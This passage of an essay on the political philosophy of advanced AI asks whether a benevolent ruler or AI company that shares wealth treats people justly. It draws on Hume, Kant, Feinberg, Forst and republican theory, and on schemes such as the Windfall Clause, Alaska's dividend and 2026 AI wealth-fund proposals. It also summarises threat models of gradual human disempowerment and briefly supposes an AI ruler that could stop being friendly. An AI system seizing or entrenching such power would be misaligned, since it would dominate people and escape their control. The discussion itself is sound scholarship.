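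The economist William Easterly doubts that even the economic successes of autocracies show much about their rulers. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly 2011) lists other explanations for why growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy. Some autocratic systems may work better than others whoever leads them, or democracies may absorb outside shocks better. Easterly also reports that growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, especially under autocracy. If a ruler's character produced the growth, one would expect it to be steadier while he stayed in office.

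Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, accept that leaders matter in general and try to identify which ones do. They examined 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years. For 93 per cent, they could not distinguish the leader's contribution to growth from zero. This does not refute Jones and Olken, because leaders can have a real effect that is hard to separate from an economy's other fluctuations. Leader quality varied more among autocrats, but so did everything else that affected growth, so good autocrats were no easier to identify. The leader with the largest clearly positive effect was Seretse Khama of Botswana, who had to win elections.

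If economists with decades of data can seldom tell which past rulers were good for growth, people choosing an absolute ruler should not be confident of choosing well. Growth is also a poor measure of goodness, since some rulers have enriched their countries while killing or imprisoning many of their people.

In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compare economic growth in democracies, dictatorships with working institutions, and personalist dictatorships, in which one person holds power. They tried eight sets of growth figures, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personalism. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, personalist regimes accounted for most of the gap. Dictatorships with institutions grew about as fast as democracies. The Becker Friedman Institute adds that whether personalist regimes grow more slowly at all depends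 on the measure of personalism.

One person with an obedient superintelligence would be the most personalist ruler possible, but the finding may not apply to him. Blattman and colleagues attribute the penalty to some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict, all of which a superintelligence might remove. Personalist rulers also depend on a narrow group of supporters, so they have reason to favour that group over everyone else. A ruler served by machines would not have that reason, but he also would not need to satisfy anyone. Past autocracies are therefore weak evidence about how rich his subjects would be. They are better evidence that when fewer people can restrain a ruler, more depends on what he is like.

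### Domination that might be worth accepting

Much of this disagreement is about whether an all-powerful ruler would treat people well. Republicans can decide whether he would dominate them without settling that question. A human ruler with a perfectly obedient AI would dominate people even if he were certain to stay kind. An AI ruler that could choose to stop being friendly would also dominate them. Luck does not deny this, and those who would prefer a single ruler to a struggle among many do not have to deny it either.

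Republicans can deny that avoiding domination matters more than everything else. Suppose a single ruler brought a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a struggle among rival AI holders brought a 20 per cent risk. A republican could choose the ruler and still regret that everyone had lost their freedom, much as someone who accepted slavery to save a child's life could still regret being enslaved. People who care only about non-interference would have less to regret, and if the ruler proved kind, they might think they had lost nothing.

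A good ruler could also govern better than people govern themselves. Rost notes that the political scientist Robert Dahl rejected rule by a wise elite partly because no group of humans had the knowledge and virtue such rule would require. A superintelligence might have both. Defenders of democracy would then have to rely on other arguments, such as David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

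Someone who judges rulers only by results could reply that producing excellent results requires no special right. Rost calls this the best argument for government by AI, but objects that people would need an independent way to tell whether the results were good. They could see whether they were healthy and well fed. On harder questions, such as what to sacrifice now for later generations, the AI might be the only one able to judge whether the measures of success were right, so people would have to take its word that it was governing well.

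The comparison between one ruler and many rivals also leaves out the possibility that several people with separate powers could control a single superintelligence, under laws that others could change. The danger of rivalry is a reason to have few superintelligences, perhaps only one, but not a reason to let one person decide what that system does. Even the optimists about a single ruler say they would prefer control by a small group that answered to the public, though they doubt that events will allow it. If they are right, people may have to accept a master as the lesser evil, but his kindness would not justify his power, since people would be accepting him only because they had failed to arrange anything better.

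## Whether a fair share given at someone's discretion is just

A master who gives everyone a fair share of what his machines produce leaves people with few material complaints, but it is less clear that he treats them justly. David Hume thought that the powerful could owe the powerless kindness without owing them justice.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are too weak in body and mind to make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks we would be bound by humanity to give them "gentle usage", but not restrained by justice at all. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and "our compassion and kindness" would be "the only check" on what we did to them.

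Hume's description closely matches what republicans mean by domination, but he does not object to it. He thinks that rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. When people are roughly equal in power, each gains by respecting the others' property if they respect his, but the strong gain nothing by following such rules toward creatures who cannot hurt them.

Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals. He says Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards Indians, and abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. In many nations, he adds, men had reduced women to a similar slavery and denied them property. *Hume on Resentment* (Baier 1980) argues that Hume wrote the passage with women in mind. His earlier *Treatise* did not make equal power a condition of justice, but its chapter on the special duties of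 chastity that society imposes on women raised the question of whether women were parties to the conventions that burdened them. His answer in the *Enquiry* was that women can usually break up the alliance of men by their charms. On this account women receive justice because they have a kind of power, and a woman without it would have to hope for gentle usage.

Baier notes that adults can agree on laws that give rights to children, who make no laws themselves. She therefore reads Hume charitably, as saying that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them. Other philosophers disagree about which creatures Hume's description fits. Zagorac (2015) reports in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that Simon Hope thinks only animals could be so unequal to us, while Brian Barry remarked that humans would fit it if they met a species with far more advanced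 technology. People living under a superintelligence would be close to Barry's case.

Hume's other conditions for justice might lapse too. He thought justice would be useless if nature gave everyone all they could want, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. A benevolent ruler with very productive machines seems to offer both abundance and kindness, but the kindness Hume imagined was mutual, so that each person could trust everyone else's discretion. His nearest real example is the family. He says the law treats the friendship between married people as strong enough to abolish all division of possessions. In practice, coverture gave most of the wife's property to the husband. Abundance also has limits, because machines cannot give everyone the same house by the sea or the final say over what the machines do.

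Zagorac argues that humane feeling protects the weak too poorly to replace justice. In Hume's account, people can feel for anyone who suffers, but they tend to act for those close to them. Creatures outside justice also have no right to claim protection when sympathy fails. Hume may be right about when the strong find justice useful, but that does not settle what they owe the weak. Few people now think that a slave's inability to resist reduced what his master owed him.

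### The same income on four different terms

Suppose an AI company pays each of a million people $3,000 a month, this is exactly a fair share of what its systems produce, and every payment arrives. The payments could rest on any of four bases.

| Basis of the payments | Who can end them | What someone can do if a payment doesn't come |
|---|---|---|
| A gift from the founder | The founder, for anyone she chooses | Ask her to reconsider |
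| A published company policy | The board, by repealing the policy | Point out that the policy includes them |
| A legal claim under laws that a ruler makes alone | The ruler, by changing the law | Sue |
| A legal claim under laws that the recipients help to make | The recipients and their fellow citizens, by changing the law | Sue, and campaign for better rules |

A policy is better than a gift because it is less personal. The founder can drop one critic from her list of gifts without anyone noticing, but a board that wants to cut off the critic has to break its own rule or stop paying a million people. Recipients can also plan around a policy, and they don't have to stay in the founder's favor.

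They also don't have to feel grateful to her. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, quote Immanuel Kant's advice that a rich benefactor should avoid seeming to put anyone under an obligation, because obligation humbles people in their own eyes. He should act as if the recipient had honoured him by accepting or, better still, give in secret. Loriaux, in *Kant and Global Distributive Justice*, counts this inequality of status between giver and recipient among the weaknesses of beneficence as Kant conceives it. The duty of beneficence also lets the giver decide how much to do, and nobody can enforce it.

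### What a claim adds to kindness

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) invented a place called Nowheresville to show what rights would add to a world that was already kind. Its people are as benevolent as human nature allows. They have duties to give to charity and obey the law, but they do not owe these duties to one another. A driver must stop at a red light because the law requires it, yet if he hits another car, its owner has no grievance against him. Masters reward deserving servants, who are grateful for a reward but do not feel wronged if they get none.

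People in Nowheresville even marry and make contracts, but they owe the resulting obligations to God or a sovereign, and only God or the sovereign can complain if someone breaks them. Feinberg compares them to a small boy who has kicked his brother and will gladly apologise to his father, but bitterly resents having to apologise to his brother.

These people lack the practice of claiming. A creditor can demand her money as her own, complain if she isn't paid, or release the debtor. Feinberg writes that having rights enables us "to look others in the eye" and feel that we are anyone's equal, which is close to Pettit's later eyeball test. Feinberg thinks self-respect depends on seeing oneself as someone who can make claims.

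Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a set of notes for a philosophy class, raises the objection that being able to criticise people might be enough for self-respect. People whose payments stopped could call the founder mean without believing that they had a right to the money. This is a fair point about self-respect, but being owed money has practical advantages over being able to criticise. The founder can agree that she has been mean and still keep the money. If the company runs short, it has to pay its debts before it gives anything away. Valentini, writing about global poverty, observes that people intuitively give justice more weight than assistance, though neither side of that debate explains why.

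When people have a claim to their share, the payer also doesn't get to decide what is good for them. Kant held that we should promote other people's happiness as they see it. But in a passage that Baron and Fahmy quote, he adds that we may refuse people things we think won't make them happy, as long as they have no right to demand those things. A founder who makes gifts may therefore stop giving to people who gamble, but a founder who owed them the money would still have to pay.

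Feinberg allows that a person can have a valid claim that corrupt or broken courts will not enforce. His argument therefore supports recognising people's rights, but does not by itself show that they need a way to enforce them. Republicans argue that they do, because if no court can make the founder pay, recipients still depend on her continuing to respect their rights.

### A say in making the rules

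Courts can enforce a claim only while the law recognises it. If a benevolent ruler makes the law alone, he can abolish people's claims as easily as the founder could stop her gifts. In *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right*, Kant describes a paternal government, whose subjects rely on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. He calls it "the greatest conceivable despotism" because he is judging governments by how far they deny people's right to run their own lives, and a paternal government denies it completely, though cruel despots are surely worse to live under.

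In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls (1999) calls societies "benevolent absolutisms" if they honour human rights but deny their members a meaningful role in political decisions. He does not consider them well-ordered. According to *Benevolent absolutism* (2014), an entry in a reference book on Rawls, this is because social cooperation requires people to give one another reasons as well as benefits. If the ruler alone decides, even reliably providing rights is only a benevolent exercise of power.

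Rawls does not require democracy, however. He accepts as well-ordered a "decent" society in which people play a substantial part in decisions through the groups they belong to. His example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. By this standard, a ruler who seriously consulted recipients about their payments might do enough. Pettit would ask for more, because a ruler who has only promised to consult people can overrule them whenever he likes.

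Some critics of Rawls argue that people who cannot take part in politics cannot protect their other rights, and so do not really have them. This argument is about security, so it would fail if the ruler were certain to respect those rights. The argument about giving reasons would still apply, because the ruler's subjects would have no part in deciding what their rights were.

### Who divides the cake

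The German philosopher Rainer Forst thinks the first question of justice is who decides what everyone receives. In *Two Pictures of Justice*, he objects that most discussions of fair shares start from a misleading picture, in which a mother divides a cake and people ask how large each slice should be. They forget to ask how the cake was made and who gets to be the mother.

Forst compares the usual picture of justice to a distribution machine that needs only the right program. Such a machine, he says, would make people "passive recipients of goods – but not of justice". Forst meant this figuratively, but the AI economy that Amodei imagined, with machines allotting resources to humans, could come close to a real one. Forst admits that it might be good for a great Leviathan to hand out manna to people in dire need. He also allows that a dictatorship that met basic needs would be better by some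 standards than a destitute democracy, but he denies that it would be more just.

Part of his argument is that people can lack the same goods for very different reasons. Someone who has lost everything in a natural disaster and someone exploited by an employer both need help, but the exploited person has also suffered an injustice. If we look only at what each lacks, we may mistake help that the exploited person is owed for generosity. Forst finds this thought in Kant, who said that the means to be generous come mostly from governments that unjustly favour some people over others. Kant asked whether a rich man's help to the needy then deserves "to be called beneficence at all".

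The same question arises for the AI company. If it built its systems from other people's writing without paying for it, or became rich because a government kept its rivals out, part of the $3,000 may be repayment, even if the founder sincerely sees it as a gift. Baron and Fahmy read Kant as hinting that wealthy givers should often see their help as a matter of justice, though they say he does not recommend that recipients see it that way. This seems backwards, because if the money is a debt, the people waiting for it have the most need to know.

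Pettit (2024), in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, agrees with Forst on nearly everything. Like Forst, he thinks good laws are not enough if a benevolent elite keeps them in place, because citizens must share control over whoever makes the laws.

Pettit ends by asking whether a democracy chooses certain arrangements because they will let people look one another in the eye, or whether the arrangements have that effect because a democracy chose them. He thinks neither he nor Forst has clearly addressed this question. He firmly takes the first view and suspects that Forst is drawn to the second.

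The answer affects whether we can call the $3,000 a fair share. If Pettit is right, a kind founder could correctly work out on her own what people need to avoid depending on anyone. Forst holds that claims to goods become justified only through procedures in which everyone can take part as an equal, so he would deny that $3,000 was a fair share before anyone had consulted the recipients.

That seems too strong. Forst himself requires shares to rest on reasons that nobody affected could reasonably reject, and he would give the worst-off a qualified veto over rules that violate their standing as equals. A conscientious founder could apply the test of reasons by herself and happen to reach the right share. But she could also be wrong without knowing it, and thinking carefully about recipients' interests does not give them the power to correct her.

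### If justice is about who has what

Philosophers who judge arrangements by their results think all this puts too much weight on who decides. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2009) opens with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge awards a child to the servant who raised him rather than the mother who abandoned him. Richard Arneson takes a similar view of political power. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, he holds that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. Utilitarians, who judge everything by its effects on welfare, reason similarly.

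On this view, whether the $3,000 comes by law or as a gift matters mainly because it affects how long the payments will last. Laws usually last longer than generosity, but there could be exceptions. Suppose a secure and generous ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending the payments, and a quarrelsome parliament has a 3 per cent chance. The ruler's gift then has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, and parliament's law about 40 per cent. A parent raising children on the money would have good reason to prefer the gift.

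This view can also account for justice toward the creatures Hume left out. Babies and animals cannot help make rules or demand what is theirs, so it is hard to see how anyone could treat them justly if justice consists in taking part in these activities. Forst could say that someone should speak for them, but a spokesman helps only if he cares about how their lives go, which is also Arneson's concern. Forst quotes Martha Nussbaum's comparison of people who trust procedures to a cook who assures her guests that the pasta must be good because it came from the best machine on the market.

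Hume thought that an infinitely intelligent being could wisely give the most property to the most virtuous people. He opposed letting humans try this because they would never agree on who deserved what.

Judging only by results works less well when past wrongs matter. Suppose two farmers each receive $3,000 a month. One lost her land in a flood, and the company seized the other's. They are now equally well off, but the company surely owes the second farmer something more. A utilitarian can recommend compensation because it discourages theft, but then what the company owes her depends on how paying her would affect other people's behaviour. She could reasonably say that the company owes her the land because it took it from her.

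If nobody has taken anything and the gift is certain to last, Arneson's argument gives no reason to change the arrangement unless people would be better off for it. He could still count a say in the rules as part of what makes people better off, since Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that people would give up money to keep a decision in their own hands. Forst denies that power is a good that anyone can distribute in this way. If a ruler grants his subjects a say but can withdraw it, they have that say at his discretion, just as they have their share.

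Arneson's side has the stronger argument about emergencies, and people who need food should not have to wait for a constitution. But an adult who lives for decades on someone's generosity may still have a complaint. She can understand and judge the rules, so excluding her from decisions about them requires a reason other than that she is well fed.

### Promises to share the wealth from AI

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a Windfall Clause, a binding promise by AI companies to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies would sign before anyone knew which of them would succeed, when the promise would cost them little. In an illustrative schedule, a company would donate 1 per cent of any profits that fell between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above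 that. A company that made $2.2 trillion in profit when world output was $110 trillion, or 2 per cent of the total, would owe about $230 billion that year.

A company could not simply repeal a contract of this kind, as it could a policy, but someone has to be able to sue to enforce it. Feinberg points out that a man who insures his life can give his wife a right to the money even though the insurer promised her nothing. A Windfall Clause could similarly name a charity or a public fund as its beneficiary. Giving eight billion people a right to sue would be much harder, and without that right they would depend on whoever ran the fund.

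In 2019 OpenAI made a promise that resembled a windfall clause. It capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times what they had put in, and anything beyond that was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold after fifteen years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors and announced plans to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

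The public may have gained from the exchange, since a large stake now could be worth more than everything above a limit that profits might never reach. But the people the original promise was meant to benefit had no vote on giving it up. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the change, and they can take the Foundation to court if it neglects its charitable purpose.

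This is a real external check, but it leaves most of humanity in a position like that of people in Nowheresville. The Foundation has a duty to benefit them, and only certain officials, elected by voters in California and Delaware, can complain if it doesn't. Someone in Texas or Kenya has no say in choosing those officials.

Founders' personal pledges give the public even less control. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away more than half of their money. Its organisers call it a moral commitment, not a legal contract. People can criticise a founder who changes his mind, but no one can claim the money unless he has already signed it over to a charity or trust. Even then, he will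 usually have chosen the cause.

An 80 per cent tax on the same fortune would raise the same amount, and a legislature would decide how to spend it. Arneson's side could reasonably question whether that would be an improvement. American voters might spend the money on themselves, while a founder might spend it on fighting malaria in countries whose people cannot vote in the United States. Those people might well be better off with the founder's gift, but they could not demand a share or help decide its size in either case.

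## Property, income and the power to refuse

People who live on a founder's gifts are at her mercy mainly because they have nothing else to live on. If they owned land or could earn a wage elsewhere, they could do without her money. Republican writers have therefore long held that a free person needs a livelihood that no one else controls.

### The balance of land

In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), the English writer James Harrington turned this idea into a theory of government. He wrote that "he who wants bread is his servant that will feed him", and that a man who feeds a whole people therefore rules them. In a farming country bread comes from land, so he concluded that political power follows the "balance" of landownership. If one man owns about three-quarters of the land, the country will be an absolute monarchy. If a nobility owns that much, it will share power with a king. If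 no small group owns more than everyone else, the country will be a commonwealth.

Harrington's reasoning was partly military: soldiers have to eat, so whoever owns the land can keep an army. He quoted Francis Bacon's praise for an English king who had kept farms large enough to support a family in plenty, with the plough "in the hand of the owners, and not mere hirelings". Such farmers made good soldiers and, Harrington thought, good citizens. To keep land ownership widely spread, he proposed a limit of £2,000 a year on the income anyone could draw from land. He reckoned that English land brought in about £10 million a year, so under this limit it could never belong to fewer than 5,000 people.

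In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another or so poor that he has to sell himself. He did not ask for equal wealth, but he thought that laws should always tend to preserve equality because circumstances always tend to destroy it.

### Dependants and the vote

Harrington begins his imaginary commonwealth by dividing its people into citizens and servants. Servants have no share in government until they can live on their own, when they become citizens. Blackstone defended England's property qualification for voters on similar grounds, saying it excluded people so poor that they had "no will of their own". The worry had some basis, because British voters declared their choice in public until 1872. A landlord could evict a tenant who voted against his wishes, so giving his tenants the vote might only have given him control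 of more votes.

Kant held as a matter of principle that people who were not their own masters should not vote. He distinguished active citizens, who may vote, from passive citizens, who have the protection of the law but no part in making it. Apprentices, domestic servants and all women were passive. A carpenter who sold what he made was active, but a labourer who chopped wood in someone's yard was not. Kant admitted that it was hard to say exactly what made a man his own master.

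Many scholars think that Kant was concerned only with economic relations, but Davies, in *Kant on civil self-sufficiency*, argues that he excluded people from active citizenship if they had to submit to a private individual's authority to survive, because he feared that their dependence would corrupt lawmaking. This reading would explain why Kant counted state officials as independent, though they lived on a salary like any servant.

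His exclusion of women does not follow from the principle, since he excluded even women with their own fortunes. The reasoning about wives was circular, because the law gave most of a wife's property to her husband and men then cited her dependence as a reason to deny her the vote.

A republic that thinks only independent people can be full citizens can either exclude everyone else or help them become independent. Révolution Française's *Republicanism and Basic Income* (2008) describes both responses in the republican tradition. Aristotle and Cicero accepted that freedom required material independence but did not want everyone to have it, whereas democratic republicans did. The secret ballot was an easier remedy for one part of the problem, because a landlord who cannot see how his tenants vote cannot punish them for their votes, though he can still punish them for nearly everything else.

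### Labour republicans

In 1828 William Heighton, a shoemaker, told a group of Philadelphia labourers that wage labour was "an iron chain of bondage". According to Oxford Politics Blog's *‘An Iron Chain of Bondage’*, he had just founded the first formal workers' party in modern history. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (Gourevitch 2015) calls such reformers labour republicans. They took the old premise that anyone who depends on another person's will is a slave and applied it to wage workers. The Knights of Labor, a union with some 700,000 members at its peak in 1886, later made the same argument.

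Their opponents also appealed to independence. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in a comment on the publisher's page for Gourevitch's book, observes that defenders of laissez-faire made civic claims for free labour. They could say that a wage worker owned his own labour and was free to quit, which no slave was. Labour republicans replied that he could leave any one employer but not all of them, because he had no land or tools and had to eat. Once he had taken a job, his employer could order him about all day.

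Their solution was for workers to own their workplaces together. Gourevitch explains that they considered the members of a cooperative free because the members controlled it equally and collectively. A member who lost a vote still had to do as the others decided, but he had as much say as anyone else, like a citizen under laws he had voted against. If the majority turned against him and he couldn't afford to leave, his equal vote would not help him much.

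A cooperative could also leave other kinds of dependence in place. A worker's share in a shoe factory did not free a wife who lived on his earnings. Dissent's *Republic of Labor* argues that Gourevitch's history overlooks how labour republicans challenged the domination of women at home. A worker-owned factory might also still be dependent on a single bank or leather supplier. Irving (2025), in *JF Bray’s Economic Republicanism*, describes the nineteenth-century writer John Francis Bray, who wanted the people to govern the whole economy. Bray combined cooperatives with markets and a loose form of economic planning.

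### Basic income, exit and shared capital

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *Supporting UBI from the perspective of different frameworks of justice* credits Pettit and the philosopher Karl Widerquist with the argument that it would give people the "power to say no" to exploitative contracts. Pettit was thinking of times when there are few employers and many people looking for work. Employers can then set almost any terms, unless workers have something else to live on. The payment should be unconditional because an official who decides which applicants deserve help also has power over them.

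In *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, Jubb (2008) argues that people are free in a market if they have a right to leave it or enough power within it. He adds that if they need a basic income for this, it will not protect them sufficiently by itself. The size of the payment also matters. A hundred dollars a month might help someone look for a better job for an extra week, but it would not let her leave a bad one.

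Robert Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, puts more trust in competition. Republicans have disagreed about markets since Rousseau condemned them and Adam Smith praised them. Smith noticed that a tradesman with a thousand customers is "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them", which Taylor quotes in the Niskanen Center's *Commercial Republicanism*. By the same reasoning, an employer who must compete with many others for staff cannot bully anyone for long. In *Exit Left* (2017), Taylor wants the state to increase competition and to pay for people to leave jobs, marriages and places where someone dominates them.

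Being able to leave a job easily protects a worker against a particular employer, but it protects her less against practices that every employer has adopted, such as software that times toilet visits. A basic income would let her turn down all of these employers, but unlike a cooperative, it would not give her a say over the software if she stayed.

Other reformers want everyone to own some capital. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed taxing inheritances to give every person £15 at twenty-one and a pension from fifty. He argued that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed everyone else compensation, and that the payment was a right, not charity. Rawls later favoured a "property-owning democracy", in which the law keeps wealth widely spread from the start instead of only taxing the rich afterwards. People who own capital have an income that doesn't depend on an employer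 or a benefits office, for as long as they keep the capital.

### When nobody needs workers

A worker who threatens to quit has some power because her employer would lose something if she left. A basic income strengthens this threat by making it believable. But the income would add nothing to her power if a machine could replace her immediately at a lower cost.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that labour is most people's main source of power. Governments build schools and courts, and companies pay good salaries, largely because productive people bring them taxes and profits. Once AI can do nearly all work, Drago and Laine argue, powerful organisations will earn their money from AI instead and lose this reason to invest in people.

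*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. States have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this need helped to bring about mass education and the vote. If machines filled all three roles, strikes and tax revolts would lose their force. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring voters or taking away their rights. Competition could bring this about without a coup or a rebellious AI, because companies and governments that kept relying on people would lose out to those that did not.

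Both works compare this future with countries that depend on oil income. In a rentier state, the government gets most of its income from a natural resource and needs little work from its citizens. Drago and Laine cite two cases from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

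Eibl and Hertog hold that rulers spend oil money according to the threats they see to their own survival, which would explain the generosity of Oman's sultan without assuming he was a good master. He came to power during a rebellion in the south of the country and had good reason to win people over. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would have much less to fear from a rebellion, and so less reason to be generous.

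Norway is the best counterexample. When Drago and Laine wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway's oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and the country remained a democracy. But it had honest officials and working courts before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is mildly encouraging for the democracies where AI companies are based. Drago and Laine are still pessimistic, because an oil state needs some workers and will one day run out of oil, and neither limit would apply to AI.

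The evidence that workers are already losing their leverage is mixed. Drago and Laine point to layoffs and to firms hiring fewer junior analysts. Workers' share of income in American business has also fallen, from over 60 per cent in 2000 to about 54 per cent in 2025, though much of the fall came before AI could do office work. On a broader measure used by Kulveit and colleagues, workers' share of the American economy has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

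Strikes provide more direct evidence. Hollywood writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in 2024, and their next contract restricted automation. In both cases, the employers still needed the workers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding into catastrophe without any serious opposition. He says these theories include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as political movements against AI. People may react to what they expect AI to do long before it does it, and he is probably right to expect resistance. But protest works best while employers and governments still need the protesters, so his objection is a reason to act early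 and does not show that people could recover their leverage later.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has depended largely on oil revenue since the 1970s, and it shares some of the money directly with its residents. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend from the fund. A statute sets the total payout at half of 21 per cent of the fund's income over five years, which is roughly half of what the fund earns in an average year.

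When oil prices collapsed, Alaska had a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 the legislature set aside about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about $666 million of it.

| | Under the formula | After the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Total for dividends | $1,362 million | $696 million |
| Each resident | about $2,052 | $1,022 |
| A family of four | about $8,208 | $4,088 |

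Everyone lost the same $1,030, so the loss hurt the poor most. It was about 7 per cent of a year's income for a single Alaskan at the official poverty line, and about 1 per cent for someone earning $103,000.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the constitutional amendment allowed the statute to pay dividends automatically, so that a governor could not veto them. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The state constitution generally forbids committing revenue to a purpose in advance, and the court held that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for dividends coming out. Legislators therefore must approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. Alaskans own the fund in common, and in 2016 it held about $70,000 for each of them, but no resident has a right to any particular payment.

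So the dividend is less secure than the formula makes it look. Alaskans were still better placed than people who live on a founder's gifts, because they got a public hearing in court, their legislators could have overridden the veto, and they could vote the governor out. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising much larger dividends. The legislature then refused to pay most of what he had promised. Dividends have since ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022. People who share control of a payment may decide to spend the money on something else, so non-domination does not guarantee a steady income.

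The dividend has never given anyone the power to refuse work either. Even the full amount in 2016 would have been about a seventh of a poverty-line income.

### A payment from an AI holder or from the state

An income that an AI holder pays directly is the least secure kind, for the same reason that a founder's pledge is insecure. Unlike an employer, the holder gets nothing in return, so recipients have nothing to withhold if the holder cuts them off, and they may not even be able to complain safely.

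If a state taxes the company and pays everyone, recipients can vote on the payments and sue for what they are legally owed. Kant's treatment of state officials suggests that this is different in kind from private support, because someone who lives on public money under general laws is not under any private person's authority. But Kant's distinction assumes that the state belongs to its citizens. A president who could stop a critic's payments would be as much a master as the founder, and would also control the police.

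A state might also come to depend on an AI company. If one company supplied most of a government's revenue, it could threaten to move abroad or slow investment whenever legislators considered a tighter law. Drago and Laine add that governments competing over AI may hesitate to tax it heavily, for fear of falling behind. If the revenue came from several rival companies, each would have less power over the government.

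### Public wealth funds

In 2026 American politicians and companies began to propose that the public own part of the AI industry. The largest plan is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, it would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He argues that these companies built their systems from the work of tens of millions of people, an argument that resembles Paine's with human knowledge in place of land.

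Newsday reports that a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that harmed the public. A yearly dividend of 5 per cent would pay every American just over $1,000, which is far too little to live on. Paying 340 million people $3,000 a month would cost about $12 trillion a year. At 5 per cent, that would require a fund of about $245 trillion, 35 times as large as the one Sanders proposes. The public's votes in the companies might therefore matter more than the cheques, at least at first.

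Smaller plans offer less control. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to finance it. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* calls these mechanisms vague. In July OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the US government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). A stake of that size would bring the government money but would rarely let it block a decision.

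The idea has support in both parties. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that President Trump said in June it would be "a beautiful thing" to make the public partners in the companies. In a survey described in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc 2026), 69 per cent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. But Sanders's bill has poor prospects in Congress, where Republicans have been sceptical.

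Some critics think public ownership would create a more dangerous master. According to Bao's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, warned that it would merge corporate and state power and could lead to mass surveillance. Republican theorists should take this seriously, because a president who chose the commissioners might gain influence over the AI companies as well as the army. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect themselves from regulation. A government that profits from a company has a reason to regulate it less strictly.

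Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. This is more plausible if citizens have some control over how the fund that holds the stakes votes its shares. For instance, citizens could elect the fund's managers, whom the president could not dismiss, and a separate agency with no interest in the companies' profits could regulate the companies.

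### Shares and computing power of one's own

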